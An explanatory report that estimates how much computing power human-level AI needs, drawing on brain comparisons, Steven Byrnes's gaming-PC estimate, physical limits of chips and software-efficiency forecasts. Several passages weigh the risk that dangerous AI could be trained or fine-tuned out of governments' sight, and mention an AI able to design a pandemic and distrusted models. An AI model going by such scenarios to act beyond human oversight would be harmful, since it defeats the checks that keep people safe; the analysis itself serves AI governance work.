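The brain also gives a rough measure of what training might cost. If it performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s and learns for about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Carlsmith's mechanistic range widens this to 10^22 to 10^26. In a later essay, Cannell estimates 10^23 to 10^25, or 10^24 to 10^26 for the same learning on GPUs, which are badly suited to a network where most connections are idle at any moment.

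By this measure, the largest AI models have had more training than a person. Cannell puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 10^25 FLOP, or ten lifetimes. The EU's legal threshold is also ten lifetimes, and California's is a hundred. If a lifetime is roughly 10^24 FLOP, a shortage of training compute can't be the main reason these models still do worse than people at some tasks. They may need better learning methods, different data or more parameters.

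People learn from much less text than language models do. Someone who heard or read five words a second without a break for 64 years would take in about 10 billion words, while a language model may train on 10 trillion tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently the brain learns from data, because people also learn from what they see and touch. Cannell estimates that the senses deliver about 10^15 bits over a lifetime, far more than the words alone.

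The brain also uses orders of magnitude less energy than AI, according to *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026). At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours over 32 years of learning, roughly what an American household uses in six months. H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need nearly 500,000 kilowatt-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP.

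A gaming card that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 320 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The brain shows that a 20-watt object can learn to reason, but it takes decades. Getting the same result within a year would require hardware at least 30 times as fast as the brain, or a better way to learn. Cannell thinks that if we fully understood how the brain works, roughly 1,000 GPUs could train a population of brain-sized agents in a month or so for about $1 million. That is far less than the leading companies spend, but far more than a hobbyist could afford.

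A common objection to the lifetime measure is that it leaves out evolution. A baby starts with a brain that hundreds of millions of years of selection have prepared for learning, while a new AI model starts with random parameters. Training the model could therefore take far more than 10^24 FLOP.

Evolution can have directly supplied only a small part of what an adult brain stores, because human DNA holds at most about one gigabyte and the synapses hold at least 100,000 times as much. The rest must come from experience. A baby inherits something more like a design: a plan for the wiring, rules for learning, and drives such as curiosity and fear. Cannell believes that AI researchers have already repeated much of evolution's search for such a design. But language models need far more text than people do, so evolution may well have found something that researchers haven't.

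Finding the design could take large computers and many failed experiments. But engineers have to find it only once, and after that anyone who gets hold of it can use it to train a model. The lifetime figure is the better guide to how much compute they would need.

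## Steven Byrnes's estimate that a gaming PC will be enough

Steven Byrnes researches the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, from January 2023, he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then the top card, could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a top gaming PC sold in 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

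Both odds apply only if someone has worked out how to build such an AI and people have then had about three years to make it efficient. Byrnes chose von Neumann to represent the ability to invent new science, which he thinks is roughly what an AI would need to create and release a new pandemic. He chose the RTX 4090 because about 130,000 people had apparently bought one, mostly for gaming at home. He thinks that if that card is enough, little short of totalitarian surveillance could keep the technology under control.

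### Running the brain's method without its neurons

Byrnes treats the brain's own compute as an upper limit on what an AI would need. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals at synapses and picks low values. He uses 10^14 synapses, because he traces the higher figure of 10^15 to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. He also allows one FLOP per signal where Carlsmith allows up to 100, partly because one model of how neurons combine their inputs uses only logical ANDs and ORs:

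10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes then argues that even this estimate is far too high. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing so, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Counting synapses gives the compute needed for the second approach. For an AI that runs the brain's learning method directly, Byrnes would cut the figure by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he offers no justification for that number.

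In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer who wanted to reproduce it exactly struggled to do so on a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Yet 25-megahertz PCs had run good imitations in the 1990s, with small errors that players could tolerate. Accepting those errors reduced the clock speed needed about 120-fold. But the programmers who wrote the imitations could see which errors spoiled a game, whereas nobody knows yet which details of a neuron an AI could leave out.

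The factor of 100 lowers Byrnes's count to around 10^11 FLOP/s, so he calls 10^14 FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound". The RTX 4090 gaming card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, just under that bound.

### How much a brain remembers

The card has 24 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per synapse, an AI would need about 4,000 times as much. Byrnes argues that a brain actually stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, and he gets there by comparing it with GPT-3. Quantization could probably shrink GPT-3 to 100 gigabytes. He guesses that it knows 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge as any person, and that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores knowledge of this kind:

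100 gigabytes ÷ 100 ÷ 0.1 = 10 gigabytes.

Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with the same amount, and Byrnes thinks even that rate is probably too high. His figure comes to a thousandth of a bit per synapse. It could be this low because synapses calculate as well as store information. A fact that the brain uses in 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses. Each patch of the visual cortex also has to learn separately how to detect edges, while a program can store the method once.

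The last check is how fast the card can read its memory:

1,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 10 gigabytes = 100 readings of the entire memory per second.

Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed, especially since people don't seem to use most of their memories at any given moment. For example, someone can look at a painting and not think of a similar drawing from school until a friend mentions it, which suggests that the brain doesn't search everything it knows several times a second.

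In June 2024 he made two corrections. A reader had pointed him to Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text alone would be about 3 gigabytes when compressed, and perhaps much more, so he raised his limit for a brain to 100 gigabytes. He kept his odds because he had already allowed for errors of that size. The graphics card can't hold 100 gigabytes. A PC could keep memories that aren't in use in its RAM, as Axel Labs did with the experts of a large language model, but the AI would then have to fetch the right ones in time.

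His second correction was that he had confused stored information with capacity. A model with 100 billion randomly initialized parameters that has trained on a single token has enormous capacity but stores almost no information. Byrnes now thinks learning requires spare capacity, because a brain keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. Developers can discard the failed hypotheses after training, which would explain why distilling a large model works better than training a small one from scratch.

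This weakens his case more than the first correction does, because he also believes that a real general AI must keep learning while it works, so it couldn't throw away all its spare hypotheses. Byrnes guesses that these hypotheses matter for fewer than 1% of the brain's signals and that a much smaller structure could handle the rest. If that guess is wrong, memory could be a severe limit after all.

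### Objections to the estimate

Several people have arrived at much larger machines:

| Estimate | Speed (FLOP/s) | What sets the size | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 at most | – | One RTX 4090 |
| A commenter on sparse networks | 10^17 on a graphics card | Reading 100 terabytes a second | 100 RTX 4090s |
| An engineer of AI chips | 7 × 10^16 | Holding 68 terabytes | 960 data-centre GPUs |
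| Cannell | About one GPU's worth | Holding the network | About 1,000 GPUs |
| Metaculus forecasters, median | 3 × 10^17 | – | About 3,600 RTX 4090s, by speed |

The commenter on sparse networks accepts Byrnes's count of signals but not the comparison with a graphics card. The card reaches its full speed only when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers. Most possible connections between neurons don't exist, and most existing ones are silent at any moment, so the card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The engineer assumes a computer needs a separate byte for every synapse. Byrnes answered that a programmer need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. If the brain represents an idea by a random set of active neurons, for example, a program could use a serial number instead. He also asked why existing programs for speech, vision and language need only a hundredth of 68 terabytes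 or far less. The engineer conceded that an AI could load specialised networks only when needed, and so use much less memory, though still more than an RTX 4090 has.

According to Byrnes, Cannell read a draft and objected more generally that compressing a memory makes it slower to use, so an AI that fit a brain's knowledge into 10 gigabytes would need far more arithmetic. For example, a compact neural network that stores a 3D scene has to use all its parameters to compute a single point, while a larger lookup table can retrieve the answer almost directly.

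Byrnes used GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly, to test whether compactness makes a model slow. He estimated that GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process one token and learn from it. If a thought takes a third of a second, the tenth of the cortex that does similar work uses about ten times as much. The usual count of six operations per parameter puts GPT-3 nearer 10^12 FLOP, which cuts its advantage to a factor of about three. Even so, compactness doesn't seem to have made GPT-3 slow. The test assumes that processing one token achieves about as much as a human thought, which is doubtful. Byrnes lowered his odds a little after hearing from Cannell.

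Another commenter wrote that Byrnes was "essentially assuming the conclusion" when he took GPT-3 to hold everything that human-level language requires. Nobody knew how much capacity that would take, which was the hardest part of the question.

The figure from the forecasting site Metaculus was the median of 108 people's forecasts of how much compute a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration. It is more than 3,000 times Byrnes's limit. He suspects that the forecasters had in mind an easier test, which an enormous language model might pass by brute force without being able to invent new science.

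Byrnes also listed the most likely ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with scale, and still haven't found it a few years later. The second is problems that nobody has thought of, and the third is that an AI really does need memory for every synapse. He thinks it less likely that researchers would use a needlessly complicated method for years without noticing which part made it work.

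The size of any error in Byrnes's estimate matters a great deal for controlling dangerous AI. If the estimate is ten times too low, a determined hobbyist would need ten graphics cards. If it is 1,000 times too low, the machine would be a small data centre, which inspectors would have some chance of finding.

### A 286 or a home computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made much stronger claims. He said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, perhaps with less fine motor control. He also wouldn't be surprised if human researchers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim.

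One objection is that a 286 can't process video fast enough. Small black-and-white video at 320 by 240 pixels and 30 frames a second has 2.3 million pixels per second. A 12.5-megahertz 286 has about five clock cycles for each pixel, and a multiplication takes 13. But a program can skip most of the pixels and process in detail only the areas where something is moving. Human eyes also see sharply only in a small central area. Yudkowsky had also allowed for clumsiness.

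Limited memory is harder to overcome. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, or about 7,000 pages of plain text. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind to manage with so little knowledge, and that a 286 is too slow to work out missing facts when it needs them. The 1995 computer has the same problem. With modern software, a good home PC of that time could match Kasparov at chess, but chess requires almost no stored facts.

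One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that a program running on a 1995 PC might be able to design better hardware for itself, because the PC could hold the genome of a simple bacterium and a model of its largest protein. Byrnes doesn't pursue the question of smaller machines, because if an RTX 4090 is enough, governments face much the same problem whether or not something less powerful would do.

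### What an upbringing costs

Byrnes's odds cover only running an AI. Estimates of the compute needed to train one differ greatly depending on whether they are based on people or on language models. Raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky put the ratio of training to a year of running at several hundred million, so the computers that trained a human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

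The language model with 10 billion parameters from the start of this report falls between the two. Training it used about 10,000 times as much compute as running one copy non-stop for a year. The training compute would be enough to generate 30 trillion tokens, while one copy generating 90 tokens a second produces 2.8 billion in a year.

Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. Some people argue that a brain has room for millions of years of learning and that humans die before they can use it. He thinks this is at most partly true, because people's skills often stop improving well before old age and he doubts that the brain's memory is that large. He guesses instead that the two kinds of learning are very different. If brain-like AI has a ratio near 20, anyone who can run it on a gaming PC could also train it on hardware that governments can't trace.

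He nevertheless thinks the ratio matters little for control, because even if only a few closely watched companies could train such an AI, its parameters would eventually leak. People could then fine-tune their copies, which takes far less compute than training and could turn a safe model into a dangerous one. This argument applies only after someone has trained the model. The ratio would still matter to governments trying to prevent that training, because they would have only a few large sites to watch if it were several hundred million rather than 20.

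### A brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) extends the claim to training. He expects someone to discover a new kind of AI that learns like a brain and can be trained from random parameters to human level on about one gaming card. Training it would take a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest language models of 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one, and knowing what runs in every giant data centre would help only slightly. He guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away.

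GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s could do that in 23 days at full speed, close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects for a training run. One RTX 4090 would take more than seven years. Byrnes says a single card might need "many months", which would require training to use closer to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4.

His main evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which has the same basic structure throughout and learns everything from vision to running a company. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. The cortex also doesn't depend on copying others the way language models do. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had never been exposed to a grammatical language created one themselves. Byrnes doubts a language model trained without grammatical text could do the same.

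He also thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it will take at most 30 person-years of research and two years to turn it into a superintelligence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he finds modest support for this in the history of language models. If the learning method itself has improved less than tenfold since the Transformer, apart from the Chinchilla correction, researchers get close to the best version of an idea quickly. Small training runs would speed this up, since researchers could test many variants in the time one large run takes today.

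Ryan Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects more gradual progress. Early versions of the new method would be inefficient and would work first on large clusters, perhaps combined with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger machine to train an AI that automates large parts of AI research. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, which passed the best humans soon after it reached the level of a skilled player. Greenblatt estimates that play far beyond human level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as skilled play, when each program is suited to the compute available. If he is right, the first such systems would appear on large clusters, where governments can see them, before a gaming PC is enough.

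Byrnes also assumes that language models will never be able to carry out large projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. The models of 2026 make that harder to believe. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, according to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture.

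Byrnes was still unconvinced in August. He argued that mathematicians can absorb the new proofs using concepts they already have, while AlphaZero built its whole understanding of chess and Go from nothing. He had also predicted that language models would remain a "mundane productivity enhancer" in the search for the new method, but models that can settle problems like these may well help find it. He has said he doesn't much care whether a person or a language model makes the discovery.

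The proofs came from companies with enormous data centres, so they don't show that a gaming card could do the same. They fit the first item on Byrnes's list of ways to be wrong, in which researchers make up for a missing principle with scale. They also suggest another way his conclusion could be right, which is that developers might shrink language models until one with von Neumann's abilities fits on a gaming card. The best models that fit on one today are about a year behind the leading models on tests, but nobody has measured how far behind they are in original research.

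## A computer at the physical limits

Byrnes's estimate is for a card people can already buy. Later machines will do more arithmetic on the same power, and physics limits how much more. Heat limits how much power a computer can use, because nearly all the electricity it draws turns into heat. A phone that gave off much more than its usual 5 watts would soon be too hot to hold.

### The cost of erasing a bit

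In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that a computer must spend to erase a bit, which means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Imagine the cell as a box with one gas molecule in it, which stands for 0 in the left half and 1 in the right. A piston erases the bit by pushing in from the right until the molecule has to be in the left half. The molecule pushes back with an average pressure of *kT* ÷ *V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *V* the volume. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives

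*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

The molecule is no hotter afterwards, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. Other kinds of memory have the same minimum because erasure turns two possible states into one. This lowers the memory cell's entropy by *k* ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much.

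One joule therefore pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts this into arithmetic by assuming ten erasures per operation. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one loses 8 bits, and the note adds a little for intermediate steps:

3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

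The figure of ten is optimistic, because a standard circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers produces more than 100 intermediate bits, and an ordinary chip overwrites them all at the next multiplication. But even a limit ten or twenty times lower would be far above what chips achieve today.

Cooling the computer doesn't get around the limit. At a hundredth of room temperature, each erasure takes a hundredth as much energy, but even a perfect refrigerator needs energy to pump that heat out into the room. This brings the total back to exactly *kT* ln 2, where *T* is room temperature.

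### How far present chips can go

Chips will probably stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit, unless engineers change how they work. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated for Epoch AI how far the present technology can go. They added up the two main costs of an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

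energy per operation = *N* × (*Q* + *c* × *L* × *V*²)

Here *N* is the number of transistors that switch, *Q* is the energy per switch, *c* is the wire's capacitance per metre, *L* is the length of wire per transistor, and *V* is now the voltage. A transistor that switched at Landauer's minimum would flip at random from heat alone, so Ho and colleagues set *Q* at 10 to 350 times that minimum. They put *N* between 30 and 3,000 for 4-bit numbers. The low end covers only a multiplier, in which a tenth of the 300 transistors switch at a time, and the high end allows for the control circuits that real chips need.

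With middle values for everything, a switch and its wire each use about 1.7 × 10^−19 joules, so 300 of each use about 10^−16 joules, which would allow about 10^16 FLOP per joule. Because the ranges are wide, Ho and colleagues sampled many random combinations of values and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

They also assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, since a multiplier for numbers twice as long needs about four times the circuitry. For 16-bit numbers the limit is then 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, 207 times what an H100 achieves. For a machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, one of the middling estimates for the human brain, the figures work out like this:

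| Chip | FLOP per joule | Power for 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10^12 | 700 watts |
| Forethought's round figure for today | 10^13 | 100 watts |
| Limit of present technology, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.4 watts |
| 200 times Forethought's figure for today | 2 × 10^15 | 0.5 watts |
| Limit of present technology, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 0.2 watts |
| Landauer's limit, ten erasures per operation | 3 × 10^19 | 30 microwatts |

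The half-watt figure is rough because it takes a gain measured from the H100 and applies it to chips that are already several times more efficient. Still, all three middle figures are low enough for a phone. At 2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, a 5-watt phone could perform 10^16 FLOP/s and a 575-watt gaming card about 10^18. The card could do 10^24 operations, the rough estimate for a human lifetime of learning, in ten days, or in about ten weeks at 16-bit precision.

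The energy efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take 21 years and arrive in the early 2040s. A more efficient chip isn't necessarily faster or cheaper. To use its full 575 watts, the card would need thousands of times the arithmetic speed of today's, and a manufacturer would have to fit the necessary circuits onto it at a price gamers will pay. For a hobbyist today, the price of hardware is a bigger obstacle than the power bill. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023.

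### Memory and heat

These figures assume that the numbers are already next to the circuits that multiply them. Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, but a model's parameters sit in separate memory chips, and fetching one bit from there costs about 5 × 10^−12 joules. To produce one token, the four-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B has to read 17 gigabytes:

17 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits × 5 × 10^−12 joules ≈ 0.7 joules.

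The arithmetic for that token, about 5 × 10^10 FLOP, takes only 0.005 joules at 10^13 FLOP per joule. A phone with enough memory could therefore produce about seven tokens a second on 5 watts, and a chip at Landauer's limit would hardly speed it up, because most of the energy goes to fetching parameters from memory. Data centres use less energy per token by applying each parameter to many users' tokens before fetching the next. This doesn't work for a single conversation, unless the model makes several attempts at a problem in parallel.

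A machine that stored one byte for every synapse would need much more power. Reading through all 100 terabytes every one to ten seconds, about as often as synapses carry signals, would alone use 400 to 4,000 watts. Byrnes's argument that a mind needs far less memory therefore affects estimates of power as well as storage.

Engineers can shorten the distance data travels by stacking memory on top of the processor. Sending a bit across a chip takes about an eighth as much energy as fetching it from separate memory, and a stack could shorten the path further. But heat from the inner layers has to escape through the outer ones. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre of chip. A stack of a hundred such layers would give off 8,600 watts per square centimetre, which no practical cooler could carry away. If each layer were 200 times more efficient, the whole stack would give off only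 43. Heat therefore restricts the shape of today's machines more than it would restrict the shape of an efficient one.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses some, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs, and flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. It loses no information, because passing its outputs through the gate again restores the inputs. Any computation can run on such gates. The leftover intermediate results would eventually fill the memory, but in 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them without losing information. The computer runs forwards, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards until its memory is as it was at the start.

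The energy saving requires circuits that also recover the electrical charge they use. An ordinary chip connects a wire directly to the supply voltage and loses ½*CV*² as heat, where *C* is the wire's capacitance. If the voltage instead rises slowly over a time *t*, the loss is about *CV*² × *RC* ÷ *t*, where *R* is the wire's resistance. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss roughly tenfold, but the machine then needs ten times as many circuits to maintain its speed. Running each computation backwards also takes more time and memory.

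Reversible computing is still experimental in 2026, and the phones, gaming cards and accelerators on sale all use ordinary logic. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to keep slow signals in step. Reversible computing could become useful well before chips approach Landauer's limit, since most of the energy they waste today goes into charging wires.

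### Limits per gram

Other limits depend on mass. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with the quantum rule that links energy to frequency, and found that a gram of matter can process at most

*mc*² ÷ *h* ≈ 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second,

where *h* is Planck's constant. Seth Lloyd derived a similar bound in 2000, about 5 × 10^47 operations per second for each gram. A computer at Lloyd's bound would have to turn its whole mass into energy for computing, so it would resemble a small nuclear explosion that somehow stayed in its case. Both bounds are more than 30 orders of magnitude above any estimate of what a mind needs from Carlsmith's mechanistic range. They put no practical limit on a gaming PC.

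### How much better software could get

Nobody has derived a limit for learning methods as Landauer did for erasure. Forethought nevertheless estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, and its estimate uses the human brain as a milestone.

The calculation starts with a guess that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, based on the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A person needs about 10^24 operations to learn, so if each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one in a brain, it would learn 10^5 times less efficiently than a person. The guess now looks too high. The largest clusters of 2026, working at 40% of their peak speed, would need about eight years for 10^29 operations, so the GPT-6 that OpenAI released this year almost certainly took far less. If it took 10^27, it would be 10^3 times less efficient than a person instead of 10^5.

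Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, break this part down:

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 | The Chinchilla rule, applied to the brain |
| Studying only what the job requires | 3 to 10 | Hours that people spend learning |
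| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Guess |
| Going beyond the best human brains | 3 to 10 | Rough calculation from IQ |
| A better learning method | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| Copies that share thoughts directly | 3 to 10 | Guess |

The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 5 orders of magnitude between GPT-6 and the brain gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. In their own paper, Davidson and Houlden start from an AI that could replace the researchers at an AI company, assume it took about 10^28 FLOP to train, and arrive at 6 to 16.

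There is little evidence for the largest factor. The Chinchilla work suggested about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one per second. By the Chinchilla rule, it has far too many synapses for that much data, and a smaller brain trained on more data could do as well with much less compute. But the rule comes from language models, and Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may follow a quite different one. One piece of data per second is also a guess. Byrnes's doubts that a brain has so much unused capacity apply here too.

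Some of the other gains would barely help a single small computer. For example, sharing thoughts directly makes large teams of AIs more capable, but doesn't help a copy working alone. Davidson and Houlden also admit that the total is much larger than any gain on record. The best documented case they cite is a hundredfold fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

The more serious problem for anyone applying this estimate to small machines is in one of their footnotes. The estimate describes how much more ability a fixed amount of compute could yield. Davidson and Houlden think that the room for cutting compute while keeping ability fixed "could be much smaller". A naive subtraction shows why. Twelve orders of magnitude below 10^29 is 10^17 FLOP, which a gaming card can do in about 17 minutes. In that much training, a model with a billion parameters could process

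10^17 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 million tokens,

or roughly the text of 130 novels. It seems very unlikely that a mind could learn science, programming and several languages from so little, however well someone chose the books. A smaller model could read more but would have less room to store what it learned. Where the minimum lies between 10^17 and the 10^24 of a human lifetime is unknown, and for control that range covers everything from a few minutes on one card to centuries.

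### The limit on multiplying matrices

AI programs spend most of their time multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and there is now an exact limit for this task. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply tables of two rows and two columns with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger table reduces the total to about *n*^2.81, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. Mathematicians call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication. By 2026 they had proved that it is below 2.3712, and many expected it to be 2, the lowest possible value, since the answer alone has *n*² entries.

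OpenAI's models proved in October 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4. The November proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The network eventually becomes smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that any exact method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices needs at least *n*^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions it uses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had doubted that the exponent was 2, but he writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he never expected a proof of any value above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus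 NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, a realistic size for a large model, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications and the new minimum is 5 × 10^8. The theorem leaves room for a 2,000-fold saving at this size, but no known method comes close to it. OpenAI's October proof shows that methods near 9/4 exist but does not give one, and according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it has "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass constructs one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). Like Strassen, he finds a block pattern that needs fewer multiplications than usual, but he calls the result "galactic". Its fixed overhead is so large that it would save computation only on tables far larger than any computer could hold.

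Faster multiplication would help least with running a model for one person. To produce one token, the program multiplies each table of parameters by a single column of numbers. The schoolbook method does this with *n*² multiplications, one for each parameter, and a faster method could not lower the exponent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives a result for thin tables that shows the lowest possible exponent is still 2 for small batches of up to about √*n* columns, or 100 in the example.

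The theorem also doesn't determine how many parameters a capable model needs, or how many tokens it must learn from. A developer who gets the same ability from a model half the size halves the computation without multiplying anything faster. A model also doesn't need to compute every product, or to compute products exactly. Mixture-of-experts models already skip many products, and quantized models approximate them.

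## Software flaws and engineered pathogens: two kinds of danger threshold

How much compute an AI needs to be dangerous depends partly on what its opponents have. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that any budget phone can now beat a world champion at chess, although the best programs keep getting stronger. Human players don't improve much, so the phone will always have enough compute to beat them, even as it falls further behind the best programs.

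A level of ability is an absolute threshold if it is dangerous whatever abilities others have, and a relative threshold if it is dangerous only while it exceeds what defenders have. Suppose that training a model with some harmful ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that better algorithms cut this 3-fold every year. If the threshold is absolute, in ten years one gaming card could do the training in about a year. Suppose instead that the threshold is relative, and that an attacker always needs a hundredth of the compute that defenders train with. If defenders' training compute grows 4-fold a year, the attacker would need about a million times as much in ten years as today.

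Software flaws are the standard example of a relative threshold, because defenders who find a flaw first can fix it. Engineered pathogens are the standard example of an absolute threshold, though neither example fits its category perfectly.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues use "access effect" for the spread of a given ability to smaller budgets, and "performance effect" for the rise in what each budget can buy. Because of the second effect, the largest companies will already have stronger models by the time an individual can train one with some dangerous ability. If the threshold is relative, the companies could keep everyone safe for as long as their lead lasts, but if it is absolute, the lead only gives them advance warning.

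Pilz and colleagues also describe cases where the lead disappears or stops mattering. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a useful advantage. In direct contests, though, even a tiny lead can matter a lot, as when the fastest trading program gets the deal. A rich defender can also run more copies, even if its model is no better. But developers can't use their strongest models for defence if they don't trust them, and those who slow down for safety may lose some of their lead.

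Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead will shrink even if the largest companies keep raising their spending. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on each training run forever. A rival starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, depends on effective compute *C*:

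*L* = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^−0.155

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. If $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP at the start, the formula gives these gaps:

| Years | Rival's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years, then shrinks even though the rival's budget keeps growing. The budget in the last row is impossible because it would be about as large as the world economy's yearly output, but a rival that stopped raising its budget would lose its lead slightly sooner. The dates depend heavily on the inputs. With the smaller exponent from OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling, the gap would be widest after about ten years. Slower algorithmic progress would also delay the meek developer.

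The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that the gap on a broad exam had narrowed. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or growing.

A small gap in loss can also accompany a large gap in what models can do. In their follow-up, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure that has an upper limit. But the gap keeps growing on a measure that rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

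The same two models can perform similarly on short tasks and very differently on long ones. Suppose one makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a task and the other in 0.1%, and that any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time, so the better model has only a small advantage. But the weaker model has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, while the better one has the same chance of finishing a task of 693 steps. The better model is therefore worth paying for mainly when the tasks are long.

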